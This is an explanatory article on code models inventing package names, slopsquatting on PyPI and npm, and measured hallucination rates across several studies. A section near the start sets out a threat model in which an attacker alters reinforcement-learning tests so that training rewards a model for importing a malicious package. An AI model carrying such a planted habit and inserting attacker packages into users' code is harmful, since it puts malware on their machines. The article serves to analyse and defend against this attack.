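# Invented package names, squatting attacks and tampered tests that reward malicious imports

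## Packages, registries and training on tests

Most software consists largely of code that somebody else wrote. Programmers use short commands to install that code as packages, which are named bundles of reusable code. The public index that holds packages is called a registry. Python's registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm, which is also the name of its installer. Language models now write much of the code that uses these packages, and they sometimes name a package that does not exist in the registry, an error researchers call package hallucination. They also sometimes give the wrong name for a package that does exist. An attacker who registers the mistaken name controls the code that people get when they install it.

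The same weakness could matter during a model's training. Developers improve coding models by having them attempt programming tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass tests. If an attacker altered the tests so that they passed only when the code imported the attacker's package, training would reward the model for importing it. Understanding this attack requires some background on how a package gets from a registry onto a machine and how a test result changes a model.

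### From an import line to running code

Take a small Python program that fits a straight line to some measurements. Its author does not need to write the mathematics, because scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package, already contains it. The program begins:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression
```

When Python reaches this line it looks for something called `sklearn` among the code already on the machine. It does not look on the internet. If it finds nothing, the program stops with an error, and the programmer installs the package:

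```
pip install scikit-learn
```

The standard Python installer is pip. According to the *pip install* page of its documentation, it reads what the user asked for, works out what else that requires, builds whatever needs building, and installs the results. To install `scikit-learn`, pip sends that name to PyPI, gets back a list of the files available under it, and picks a version that suits the machine. Pip has no description of what the programmer wanted beyond the name, so it cannot detect that a package with a plausible name does something else. The next time the program runs, Python finds `sklearn`, loads it, and executes its code.

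A Python package can have one name in the import line and another in the install command. Code imports scikit-learn as `sklearn`, but the registry lists it as `scikit-learn`. The publisher chooses both names, and no rule makes them match. (In JavaScript they normally do.) Somebody who sees only the import line has to know the install name or guess it, and the natural guess, `pip install sklearn`, is wrong. This mistake is harmless because the scikit-learn maintainers keep a placeholder on PyPI under `sklearn` so that nobody else can take the name. Most projects have no such placeholder. PyPI doesn't reserve import names either, so two unrelated packages can each supply a module called `sklearn`, and a successful import does not prove that the right package is installed.

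### Who may publish, and what the registry checks

Anyone can open an account and publish. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, describe uploads to the open registries as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. PyPI does ask for a second login factor, which Stéphane Robert, who blogs about software operations, dates to January 2024. That shows that the person logging in controls the account, and leaves open who the person is. Apart from reserved names and near-copies of existing ones, a free name goes to whoever claims it first, at no charge. The package is then available to the world almost at once. PyPI tells installers to reuse a listing for ten minutes before asking again, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2, so a new upload may take about that long to appear. (PyPA is the Python Packaging Authority, the group that maintains pip.)

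PyPI inspects uploads, but it mostly checks the archive format, and malware in a well-formed archive breaks none of the format rules. PyPI's *Archive Formats* lists grounds for rejection such as duplicate files inside an archive, invalid filenames and data after the archive's end. The registry tightened these rules in November 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, explains that the new checks target archives that two programs could unpack differently, which might let a security scanner check different files from the ones an installer unpacks.

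Registries remove malicious packages after publication, when somebody notices them. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) reports that Seth Larson, the security developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, said the amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed was 60% higher than a year earlier. The figure counts only the malware people caught, so the increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. People could install those packages for some time before they were removed.

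The protections that package registries added or announced in 2026 make it harder to hijack a package that already belongs to someone. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that someone with a maintainer's stolen credentials could otherwise poison an old, trusted release. A redesigned project page, which PyPI (2026) announced in November, has a security tab showing where the release files came from. GitHub, which runs npm, published *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), which sets out a plan to stop automated tokens from publishing without a human's approval from about January 2027. But an attacker who registers an unused name is its legitimate owner as far as the registry can tell, and so can approve the release personally and even display an accurate record of where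 the files came from.

### When a package's code gets to run

A package's code can run during installation and when a program imports it. The installer determines which of these happens by default, and npm's default changed in July 2026.

Python packages come in two formats. A wheel is ready-built, so installing one mostly means copying files. A source distribution must first be built, and the blog post *Use "pip install" safely* notes that the build may execute a setup script containing arbitrary Python. According to an older copy of pip's *User Guide*, pip prefers wheels and falls back to source archives when it finds no suitable wheel. That preference gives little protection against a hostile publisher, who chooses which formats to upload. PyPA's *Secure installs* states that, by default, using pip "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can refuse all source distributions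 with `--only-binary :all:`, but this option is off by default. The highlights of pip 26.2 include no change to that default. They include an experimental way to isolate builds, but this gives the build a separate set of Python packages and does not isolate it from the rest of the machine.

For most of its history npm was even more permissive. When a user installed a package, npm by default ran any installation scripts in that package and in every package it depended on. Nesbitt (2026) observes in *npm's defaults are bad* that very few packages need such scripts, and that most of those compile C or C++ code. An attacker who had compromised axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, used this default. The attacker published a harmless version of a new package, published a malicious version eighteen hours later, and then made the compromised axios release depend on it. Installing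 that release was enough to put a remote-control program on the machine.

Since version 12, npm no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. By default, it also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the block on scripts also covers native code that npm used to compile even when no script specified it. Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, had already blocked dependencies' scripts. However, in late November 2026 Nesbitt was still listing new releases of npm 11, which runs the scripts unless the user changes the setting.

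Neither npm's new default nor refusing source distributions has any effect at import. When a Python program imports a package, Python runs the package's top-level statements before the program calls any of its functions. That code has the same access as the program, which on a developer's machine often includes private files, passwords and the network. Blocking code at installation therefore delays malicious code until a program imports the package. If an AI coding agent installs the package and runs the program right away, the delay may last a few seconds.

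### Indirect dependencies and lockfiles

The command `pip install scikit-learn` also installs the packages scikit-learn relies on, such as NumPy and SciPy, and any packages those rely on in turn. Programmers call these indirect or transitive dependencies. They add up quickly. InfoQ (2026) reports that when the developer Simon Willison recorded everything that two of his own Python tools needed, the record ran to 519 lines.

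A record of this kind, called a lockfile, lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Python has a standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, and pip gained experimental support for installing from one in version 26.1. According to *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026), fixing the version protects a project against a malicious new release, and the hash protects it against a swapped file. The hash works even if somebody breaks into PyPI itself, because the installer compares fingerprints before it executes anything.

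Schütze assumes that the reader has already vetted the packages. That assumption fails when a model supplies a wrong name and nobody checks it. The lockfile then records the attacker's package with the correct version and hash, and every colleague who installs from the file gets the same malware.

### How tests train a coding model

A language model first learns by predicting text, and developers then train it further for particular kinds of work. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides this later training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, a second model, trained to evaluate answers, scores the first model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an ordinary program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, does the scoring. Tests suit code well because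 a computer can run them thousands of times without a person reading the results.

Suppose a model's task is to write a function that takes some points and returns the slope of the line that fits them best. The developer prepares an environment, which consists of the task, any accompanying files, the installed software, the tools the model may use, and the verifier, the program that turns an attempt into a reward. Here the verifier is a handful of tests. One might supply points from a line with slope 2 and check that the function returns 2. The environment runs in a sandbox, an isolated space that prevents faulty code from doing damage outside it.

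The model then makes several attempts at the task, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. One uses scikit-learn, another does the arithmetic by hand, another gets a sign wrong, and another crashes because it imports a package that the sandbox does not have. The verifier runs the tests on each attempt and, in the simplest scheme, gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If five pass, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices in those five become slightly more likely and the choices in the other three slightly less. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm of this type, scores each attempt against the average of its group. The process repeats over many tasks.

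An update like this applies to the whole attempt. The algorithm receives one score for perhaps hundreds of lines, so it reinforces everything in a passing attempt, including an import that the solution never needed. Over many attempts, the effects of useless imports tend to cancel out, because they appear in failures about as often as in successes. But the effect of an import that decides whether the tests pass accumulates. In a sound environment this helps the developer, because importing a missing package causes a crash and earns no reward, which discourages invented names. But the import succeeds if the sandbox can install from the public registry and somebody has registered the invented name.

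If all eight attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the task. Verma calls this advantage collapse. A reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least some of the time. A rising reward also doesn't show that the model is learning what its developers wanted. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, even though nobody had attacked the run.

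### From a wrong name to a trained habit

Spracklen and colleagues show the first part of the chain in a flowchart. An attacker asks a model for code, notices that the answer relies on a package that does not exist, and publishes malware under that name. Later, another user asks a similar question, gets the same package name, and installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled names.

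An attacker who can alter the tests in a training environment could make passing depend on importing a chosen package. Attempts that import the package would then score higher than those that don't, so each update would make the import more likely. After release, the model would add the import to users' programs. A name the model already tends to invent would suit this attack, because some attempts would import it without prompting and the reward would reinforce them. Researchers have measured how often models invent and repeat package names, and have documented malicious packages with deceptive names. The training attack, however, is a threat model based on results from similar attacks, and it has never been demonstrated in full.

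## Why code models name packages that do not exist

A language model writes all text, including package names, in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text.

Suppose a user has asked how to fit a line to some data, and the model has written `pip install`. Package names nearly always follow that command in the training text, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to tokens that could begin one. Suppose the next tokens spell `scikit-`. Several real packages begin that way, including `scikit-learn` and `scikit-image`, and the request for a fitted line makes `learn` the most likely ending, which gives the right name. If the user had asked for something obscure,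 the most likely ending might have been a word describing that task. The model would have calculated it the same way whether or not anyone had published a package under that name. The model holds no copy of the registry, and unless developers have given it a search tool, nothing contacts PyPI until somebody runs the command.

A wrong name also comes without warning, because an expression of doubt is unlikely to follow `pip install`. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistaken first half of a name makes a matching second half more likely. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) lists this compounding of errors among the general causes of hallucination, along with contradictory training text and a training objective that rewards fluency more directly than truth.

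### The kinds of wrong name

Some wrong names recombine parts of real ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated an earlier study's tests on five newer models. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` one line above the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. No outsider can register the nonexistent name, because the part before the slash is an npm scope that belongs to the OpenTelemetry project. Other wrong names are slight misspellings of a real package's name, and some resemble nothing in the registry.

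*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measures the edit distance of invented names, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn a wrong name into the nearest real one. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits away from a real package, 37.9% were three to five away, and 48.6% were six or more away. Secondary reports often turn these results into 38% joined names, 13% misspellings and 51% pure inventions, but the paper has no such categories, and those figures add up to 102%. The 51% probably comes from adding the paper's 13.4% and 37.9%, which makes 51.3%. If so, the secondary reports have labelled the names closest to real packages as pure inventions.

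Edit distance cannot sort names into the three kinds. A name made by joining two eight-letter names is eight edits away from each, so it looks like a pure invention. A small distance can be a coincidence, because the registries are so crowded. Churilov found that of the 104 names that all five models invented, 81 were within two edits of some registered package and 54 were within one, but concluded that little can be inferred from this.

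In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found much closer matches in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Excluding confusions between crates and modules, 86% of the wrong names were within five edits of a real crate's name, and a third lacked a hyphen that the real name has. Some of this closeness may come from extraction errors, because five of the ten most frequent wrong names consist of a standard Rust type with one stray letter in front, which looks like a formatting character that the extraction program misread.

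A name can also be correct in the code and wrong in the install command, as `sklearn` is. Researchers who count import lines can easily mistake these valid imports for invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues therefore read install commands and asked each model which packages its code needed, instead of relying on import lines. Churilov counted import lines at first, but the latest version of the study removes 144 to 207 mentions per model, or 10 to 14% of each model's supposed inventions, because they were correct imports of real packages. Treating Python's built-in modules as inventions also inflates the measured rate, by up to 9.4 percentage points in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026).

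In Rust, about 45% of the wrong names that Zheng and colleagues counted were real modules that the model treated as separate crates. That figure depends on telling mistakes apart from valid code, since a Rust program that has imported a standard module can then use its short name. A line of code that names a crate also does not download it unless the project lists the crate in a separate file.

Sometimes an invented name belongs to a real package in another language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages on npm, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. A user who looks up one of these names may find documentation for the JavaScript package. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts names from the wrong ecosystem as package hallucinations. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues judged that 39% of the frequent wrong names, again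 excluding modules, came from other languages or from operating-system interfaces.

Finally, a model can name a real package that does not suit the task. This error is not package hallucination, and a registry lookup will not catch it. Djire and colleagues tried to measure it by comparing each model's recommendations with the packages whose descriptions most resembled the task. Only 13 to 15% of the recommended names matched. The measure is strict, since a useful package with a differently worded description counts as a miss. An invented name becomes this kind of error as soon as an attacker registers it, which is why Churilov judged each name by whether the package existed when the model wrote the name.

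### Rare names and rewarded guesses

Spracklen and colleagues call the causes an open question, but they tested one possible cause and largely ruled it out. They expected many of the invented names to belong to packages that were deleted after developers collected the training data. Of the 12,871 deleted packages they found, only 133 appeared among the invented names.

A better-supported explanation is that most package names are too rare in training text for a model to learn reliably. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that models fabricate most about concepts rare in their training data, and reports that models treat non-existent concepts much as they treat rare ones.

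Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They compare generating a true statement with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random plausible errors. Use the model to sort it, by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then, in simplified form:

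generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output and the training text fall above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. So a model that has fitted its training text well must still generate errors wherever it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes. This result does not depend on the model writing one token at a time.

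The bound is most concrete for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. We can estimate how many of these facts never appeared in the training data from the number that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays and dissertation titles as examples, so applying their argument to packages is an inference. It seems reasonable, because nothing about reading web pages implies that the package for it should be called `beautifulsoup4`. But package names are less arbitrary than birthdays, and their patterns help a model produce right names as well as convincing wrong ones.

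The best evidence about packages themselves comes from comparing older and newer topics. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python invented names more often, by about 10% on average, when the question or package had become popular in 2023. The researchers attribute this at least partly to training data that ended too early. When Churilov repeated the test in 2026, all five models still did worse on the newer half of the same prompts, although they had presumably seen plenty of text from 2023. This suggests that the early cutoff isn't the only cause. Newer packages being rarer in the training data could explain the result, but neither study measured how often each package appeared there.

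Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, a patch that passes the unit tests earns credit and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point and the same guess has an expected score of −0.4, so abstaining is better.

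This argument also applies to coding tasks, although training on tests does discourage invented packages. A model that admits it doesn't know of a suitable package scores zero, just as it would for inventing one, and a guessed name is sometimes real, so guessing still has the higher expected score. The role of this incentive in package hallucination is conjecture, because none of the package studies changed the scoring to see whether models invented fewer names.

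### Tutorials and naming conventions

Rarity may explain why a model lacks the right name, but not why it produces one particular wrong name. Churilov suggests two sources for the wrong names, the first of which is informal usage. Tutorials, forum posts and documentation often use a package's import name or a nickname, and a model trained on enough of them may learn to install the package under that name. Churilov did not search training data for the wrong names, which would be the obvious test.

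The second cause is a naming convention that models extend too far. Programs written with Ember, a JavaScript framework, can import code from `@ember/service`. That looks like the name of an npm package, but Ember ships the module inside its main package, so npm has nothing to install under that name. All five models treated four Ember modules as packages. Those four account for 148 of the 209 mentions of npm names that all five models invented. Some of the 148 may be correct Ember code, since Churilov's correction for valid import lines covers only Python. Ember's developers own the `@ember` scope on npm, so an attacker can't publish packages under these names.

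Wrong names tend to have the right form in other languages too. Go packages usually have web addresses as names, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models mostly gave addresses on sites that do host Go packages but got the rest of the address wrong. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the confusion of modules with crates comes from Python, where modules and packages look alike in an import line. These errors are consistent with models overextending conventions, but establishing that as the cause would require changing the training text and seeing whether the errors changed with it.

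### Why the same wrong name comes back

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so the same prompt produces the same probabilities. The model will write an invented name on nearly every run if that name has most of the probability, but it may write a different name each time if hundreds of unlikely names share the probability. This would explain why Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names reappeared in all ten repetitions of a prompt, while many others never did.

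Different models make the same mistake when the same text or convention leads them to it. The Rust results fit this explanation. Of the module names mistaken for crates, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other wrong names. Standard modules appear throughout the public code that every company trains on, while a name that a model makes up may appear nowhere. Churilov found that the invented names of DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped far more than those of any other pair of models. The data could not show whether the two had shared training data or had arrived at similar naming patterns separately.

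Slopsquatting depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly. The attacker has to register the name before victims ask a model for code, so a name that appears only once is no use. If models from several companies invent the same name, one registration can reach users of all of them.

### Temperature, model size and self-checks

Random sampling is only part of the reason code models invent package names, although Spracklen and colleagues describe hallucination as a by-product of it in their shorter article. In their own main tests, they set the temperature to 0.01 when asking the open models for package names. Temperature controls how often the sampling program picks a less probable token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The models still invented names at 0.01, where almost no randomness remains.

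Higher temperatures raised the rate of invented package names in all four models for which the researchers varied the setting. The rate for OpenAI's models rose slightly between 0 and 1 and steeply after that, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 at the maximum of 2. The researchers also tried settings that exclude improbable tokens, but the rate rose slightly.

Later results on the effect of temperature are mixed. Djire and colleagues compared sampling at temperature 1 with always taking the most probable token, using eight small open models and four programming languages. The average rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters improved greatly, while the smallest DeepSeek-Coder got worse in every language. The average should be treated with caution because two other models have identical figures under both settings in all four languages, which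 is unlikely if the runs were separate. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature. One large Qwen model stayed near 21% even at a temperature of 5, whereas the open models that Spracklen and colleagues tested named more invented packages than real ones at that temperature. Lowering the temperature would not stop a model from mistaking a module for a crate if that mistake is its most probable answer. This may often be the case, but nobody has tested it.

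Model size is also a poor predictor of how often a model invents package names. Djire and colleagues report rates 18 to 20 percentage points lower for the larger model in each of three families. Much of that gap comes from prompts that the small models answered with long lists of wrong names. When the researchers averaged the rate prompt by prompt, the gap shrank to between 2 and 6 points. Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of size across six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the smallest and largest both had rates of about 20%. In Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov had partly credited this to Haiku's extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, but withdrew the explanation because neither model had used it.

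Models can often recognise names they have invented. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to call every name valid. A model can therefore have information about which names are real but not use it when writing code. The argument from Kalai and colleagues makes this less surprising, since judging one name is easier than producing a correct one from a vast number of candidates. The test may also have been fairly easy, because the real packages that models name tend to be well known.

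This ability does not reliably improve a model's answers. When Djire and colleagues had models review and revise their own recommendations, the rate of invented names for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell by 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the language. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on Python, self-review lowered the rate from 16.1% to 13.0% in tests by Spracklen and colleagues but raised it from 12.6% to 26.4% in tests by Djire and colleagues.

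## How often models invent package names

Published rates of package hallucination range from about 2% to more than 60%. Models and programming languages differ, which accounts for some of that spread, but researchers also count different things. Suppose a model answers five programming questions:

| Answer | Packages named | Of which invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
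| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The model named ten packages and invented three of them, so its rate per mention is 30%. All three are in the first of its five answers, so its rate per answer is 20%. Some researchers instead average the rates of the individual answers. The first answer's rate is 50% and the others' are 0%, so the average is 10%. If the three invented names had appeared in three different answers, the rate per mention would still be 30%, but the rate per answer would be 60%.

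The rate per mention is convenient for comparing models, but the rate per answer matters more to a programmer, since one wrong name is enough to install malware. For a coding agent, which issues many commands per task, the rate per task may be the most useful. *StateMirror* (2026) analysed 120,801 commands from one such agent and found that 7.9% contained invalid references, for example to things that did not exist. Runs averaged about 27 commands, so these errors appeared in 32.3% of successful runs and 46.6% of failed ones. The study covers invalid commands of all kinds, but a low rate of invented packages could add up over a long task in the same way.

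### The 2024 baseline

Most later work starts from the figures of Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models that ranked highly on a coding leaderboard in January 2024. Three came from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The other half were coding requests that a Llama 2 model wrote from the descriptions of widely downloaded packages. All 16 models wrote Python, and 14 also wrote JavaScript. Each model answered about 19,200 prompts per language, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

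The researchers then collected package names in three ways. They searched each answer for install commands. They showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original question and asked which packages would help to solve it. A name counted as invented if it was missing from their lists of PyPI and npm packages, which dated from 10 January 2024. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. These included 205,474 distinct names.

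The 19.7% is a share of package names, so it does not mean that a fifth of AI-written code contains an invented package, as people often assume. The paper does not report how many code samples contained one. Adding up the paper's tables shows that only about 3% of the names came from install commands in the code samples, while the models gave the rest in reply to the two follow-up questions. About 13% of the names in the install commands, which a user could paste straight into a terminal, were invented.

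The follow-up questions may have raised the rate. Both told the model to begin its reply with a package name, so a model that followed the instruction had to name one even if the task needed none. The only exception was that the question that showed the model its code allowed "None" if there was no code. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, and the rate was higher for Stack Overflow questions than for requests based on real packages in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and language.

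A model might also name one of Python's built-in modules. When Djire and colleagues tested eight small models under ordinary settings, counting these modules as inventions raised the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because somebody might already have registered some of the invented names, which would then have counted as real.

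The 19.7% is also a poor guide to any particular model, because open models produced most of the names. The three OpenAI models averaged 5.2% and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. The paper gives 3.59% as the model's overall rate, but the detailed tables show that this is the Python figure. CodeLlama 7B had the highest rates, at 26.1% in Python and 35.7% in JavaScript. Models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent more of them.

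The rates Spracklen and colleagues found were well below the first published estimates. A 2023 blog post by Bar Lanyado had reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. In Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests, the rates were 5.76% and 4.05% respectively. They do not explain the gap, which could have come from either harder questions or a different unit of measurement.

### How often a name comes back

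Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times to see how often models repeated the name. The models repeated it in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, more than once for 58%, and never for 39%. The test used four models and covered only Python.

The temperature settings may partly explain why so many names returned either always or never. In the main experiment, the open models answered the package questions at a temperature of 0.01 but wrote their code at 0.7. If the repetition test used the same settings, a follow-up question with fixed wording would have received nearly the same reply every time, while a question that included newly written code would have changed from run to run. Spracklen and colleagues give the usual default temperature as 0.7 to 1, so ordinary users might see less repetition than the test suggests.

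Models also sometimes recommend "skills" that do not exist. Skills are bundles of instructions that coding agents can install for particular tasks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that models repeated particular invented names in up to 7.8 out of 10 runs. Models from different companies also invented the same names, and the 500 names most useful to an attacker would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in the paper's repetition experiment. Skill names often simply describe a task, so models may converge on them more easily than on package names.

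### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the 2024 prompts, unchanged, to five newer models and collected one answer per prompt from each model, with no follow-up questions. This produced 199,840 answers. A program extracted the package names from the install commands and import lines in each answer. The results below come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which replaces earlier versions whose range of 4.62–6.10% people still quote.

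| Model | Invented, per mention | Answers with an invented name | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

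The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.15% and 3.39% of their answers contained an invented name. The rate per answer is lower because many answers mention no package. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, mentioned roughly 20,000 packages in 39,969 answers. At a rate of 2.5% per answer, a programmer who makes 30 unrelated requests has about a 53% chance of getting at least one invented name.

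GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because of its refusals. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, including empty answers and the answer "none". Some of these may have been reasonable, because not every Stack Overflow question calls for code. Without the refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per answer rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, and two of the other models have lower rates. The adjusted figure is still uncertain, because the model may have declined the questions on which it would otherwise have guessed, and because Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money. Its rate per mention does not differ significantly from those of Gemini and DeepSeek.

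The lowest rate in 2026, 3.63%, is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in 2024. This is weak evidence that the leading models made no progress, because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov read the names in the code the models wrote, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. Churilov also concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared among the leading models, since DeepSeek V3.2 performed about as well as Gemini. That conclusion rests on a single open model, which is far more capable than most of the open models from 2024.

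### Live registry checks and import names

Churilov's rates are about a fifth lower in the current version of the paper than in the earlier ones, although the models' answers are the same. The earlier versions compared each name with the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published. Those lists were older than the answers, so the earlier versions counted any package published in the meantime as invented.

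For the current version, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly on 7 and 8 November 2026. The program used two methods for each registry and treated a name as missing only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. As a result, 161 names no longer counted as inventions because their packages already existed when the models answered. Another 25 names still counted because their packages appeared only later.

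Correct import lines had caused a larger error. Churilov now removes a name from the count if it appears only in import lines and a published table of about 1,157 common import names links it to a real package. The name stays if any answer told the user to install it.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, these corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that the registries would not accept as names. The rest were 11 names whose status remained unclear after the checks and one spelling variant of a real package.

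### Python and JavaScript trade places

In 2024 the models invented package names more often in JavaScript, at an average rate of 21.3%, than in Python, at 15.8%. In 2026 all five models invented them more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points when measured per mention. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions more thoroughly than Python's, which are less uniform.

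The change in method may explain part of this. On the requests based on real packages, GPT-4 Turbo already invented packages slightly more often in Python (3.3%) than in JavaScript (2.6%) in 2024, as did three of the other 13 models tested in both languages. GPT-4 Turbo's overall rate was higher in JavaScript because of the Stack Overflow questions, where the follow-up questions could push a model to name a package it did not need, which Churilov's method doesn't do.

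Churilov's method may also overstate the Python rate. Its table of import names omits rarer packages, so some correct Python imports still count as inventions. JavaScript has few such cases because its import and install names normally match. Churilov notes that the gap between the two languages remained after the common cases were removed, and expects the rarer cases to occur mostly among names that only a few models produce. How much of the gap these rarer cases account for is unknown.

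### Names that all five models invented

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An earlier count of 127, which people still quote, wrongly included 26 names that had appeared only in correct import lines. It also did not match the stored data, which contained 139.

These 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42%), an average of about 26 mentions each. The study shows that a small group of names keeps coming up across different questions and models. Churilov collected only one answer per prompt, so the study cannot show how reliably a model repeats a name when a user asks the same question again.

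In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. The two findings are compatible, because a count of distinct names gives equal weight to a name that appeared once and one that appeared a hundred times. Most of the distinct names in Churilov's data also came from only some of the models. In an average pair of models, both invented 22% of the names that either invented. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 34%, or 344 of 1,005 names.

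A low overall rate of invented package names is of limited reassurance if models from several companies keep inventing the same few predictable names, although outsiders cannot register all of them.

### Small models and other languages

Many programmers run small open models on their own computers, and those models still invent package names much more often. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages, had GPT-4o-mini write a coding task from each package's description, and asked the models to recommend packages for the task. They then checked the recommended names against registry lists from March 2026. Across the four languages, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

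On average, the eight models invented package names at rates of about 22% in Python, 23% in JavaScript, 35% in Ruby and 38% in Rust. The highest single rate was 63.1%, for the smallest Qwen model in Rust, or 39.8% when averaged prompt by prompt.

These figures come from a direct request for a list of packages, so they are closer in method to the 2024 study than to Churilov's. A model asked for a list may name more packages than a program would need. Llama 3.1 8B recommended more than 11 per prompt in Python. The difference in method makes it hard to say how much worse the small models are than the ones Churilov tested, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

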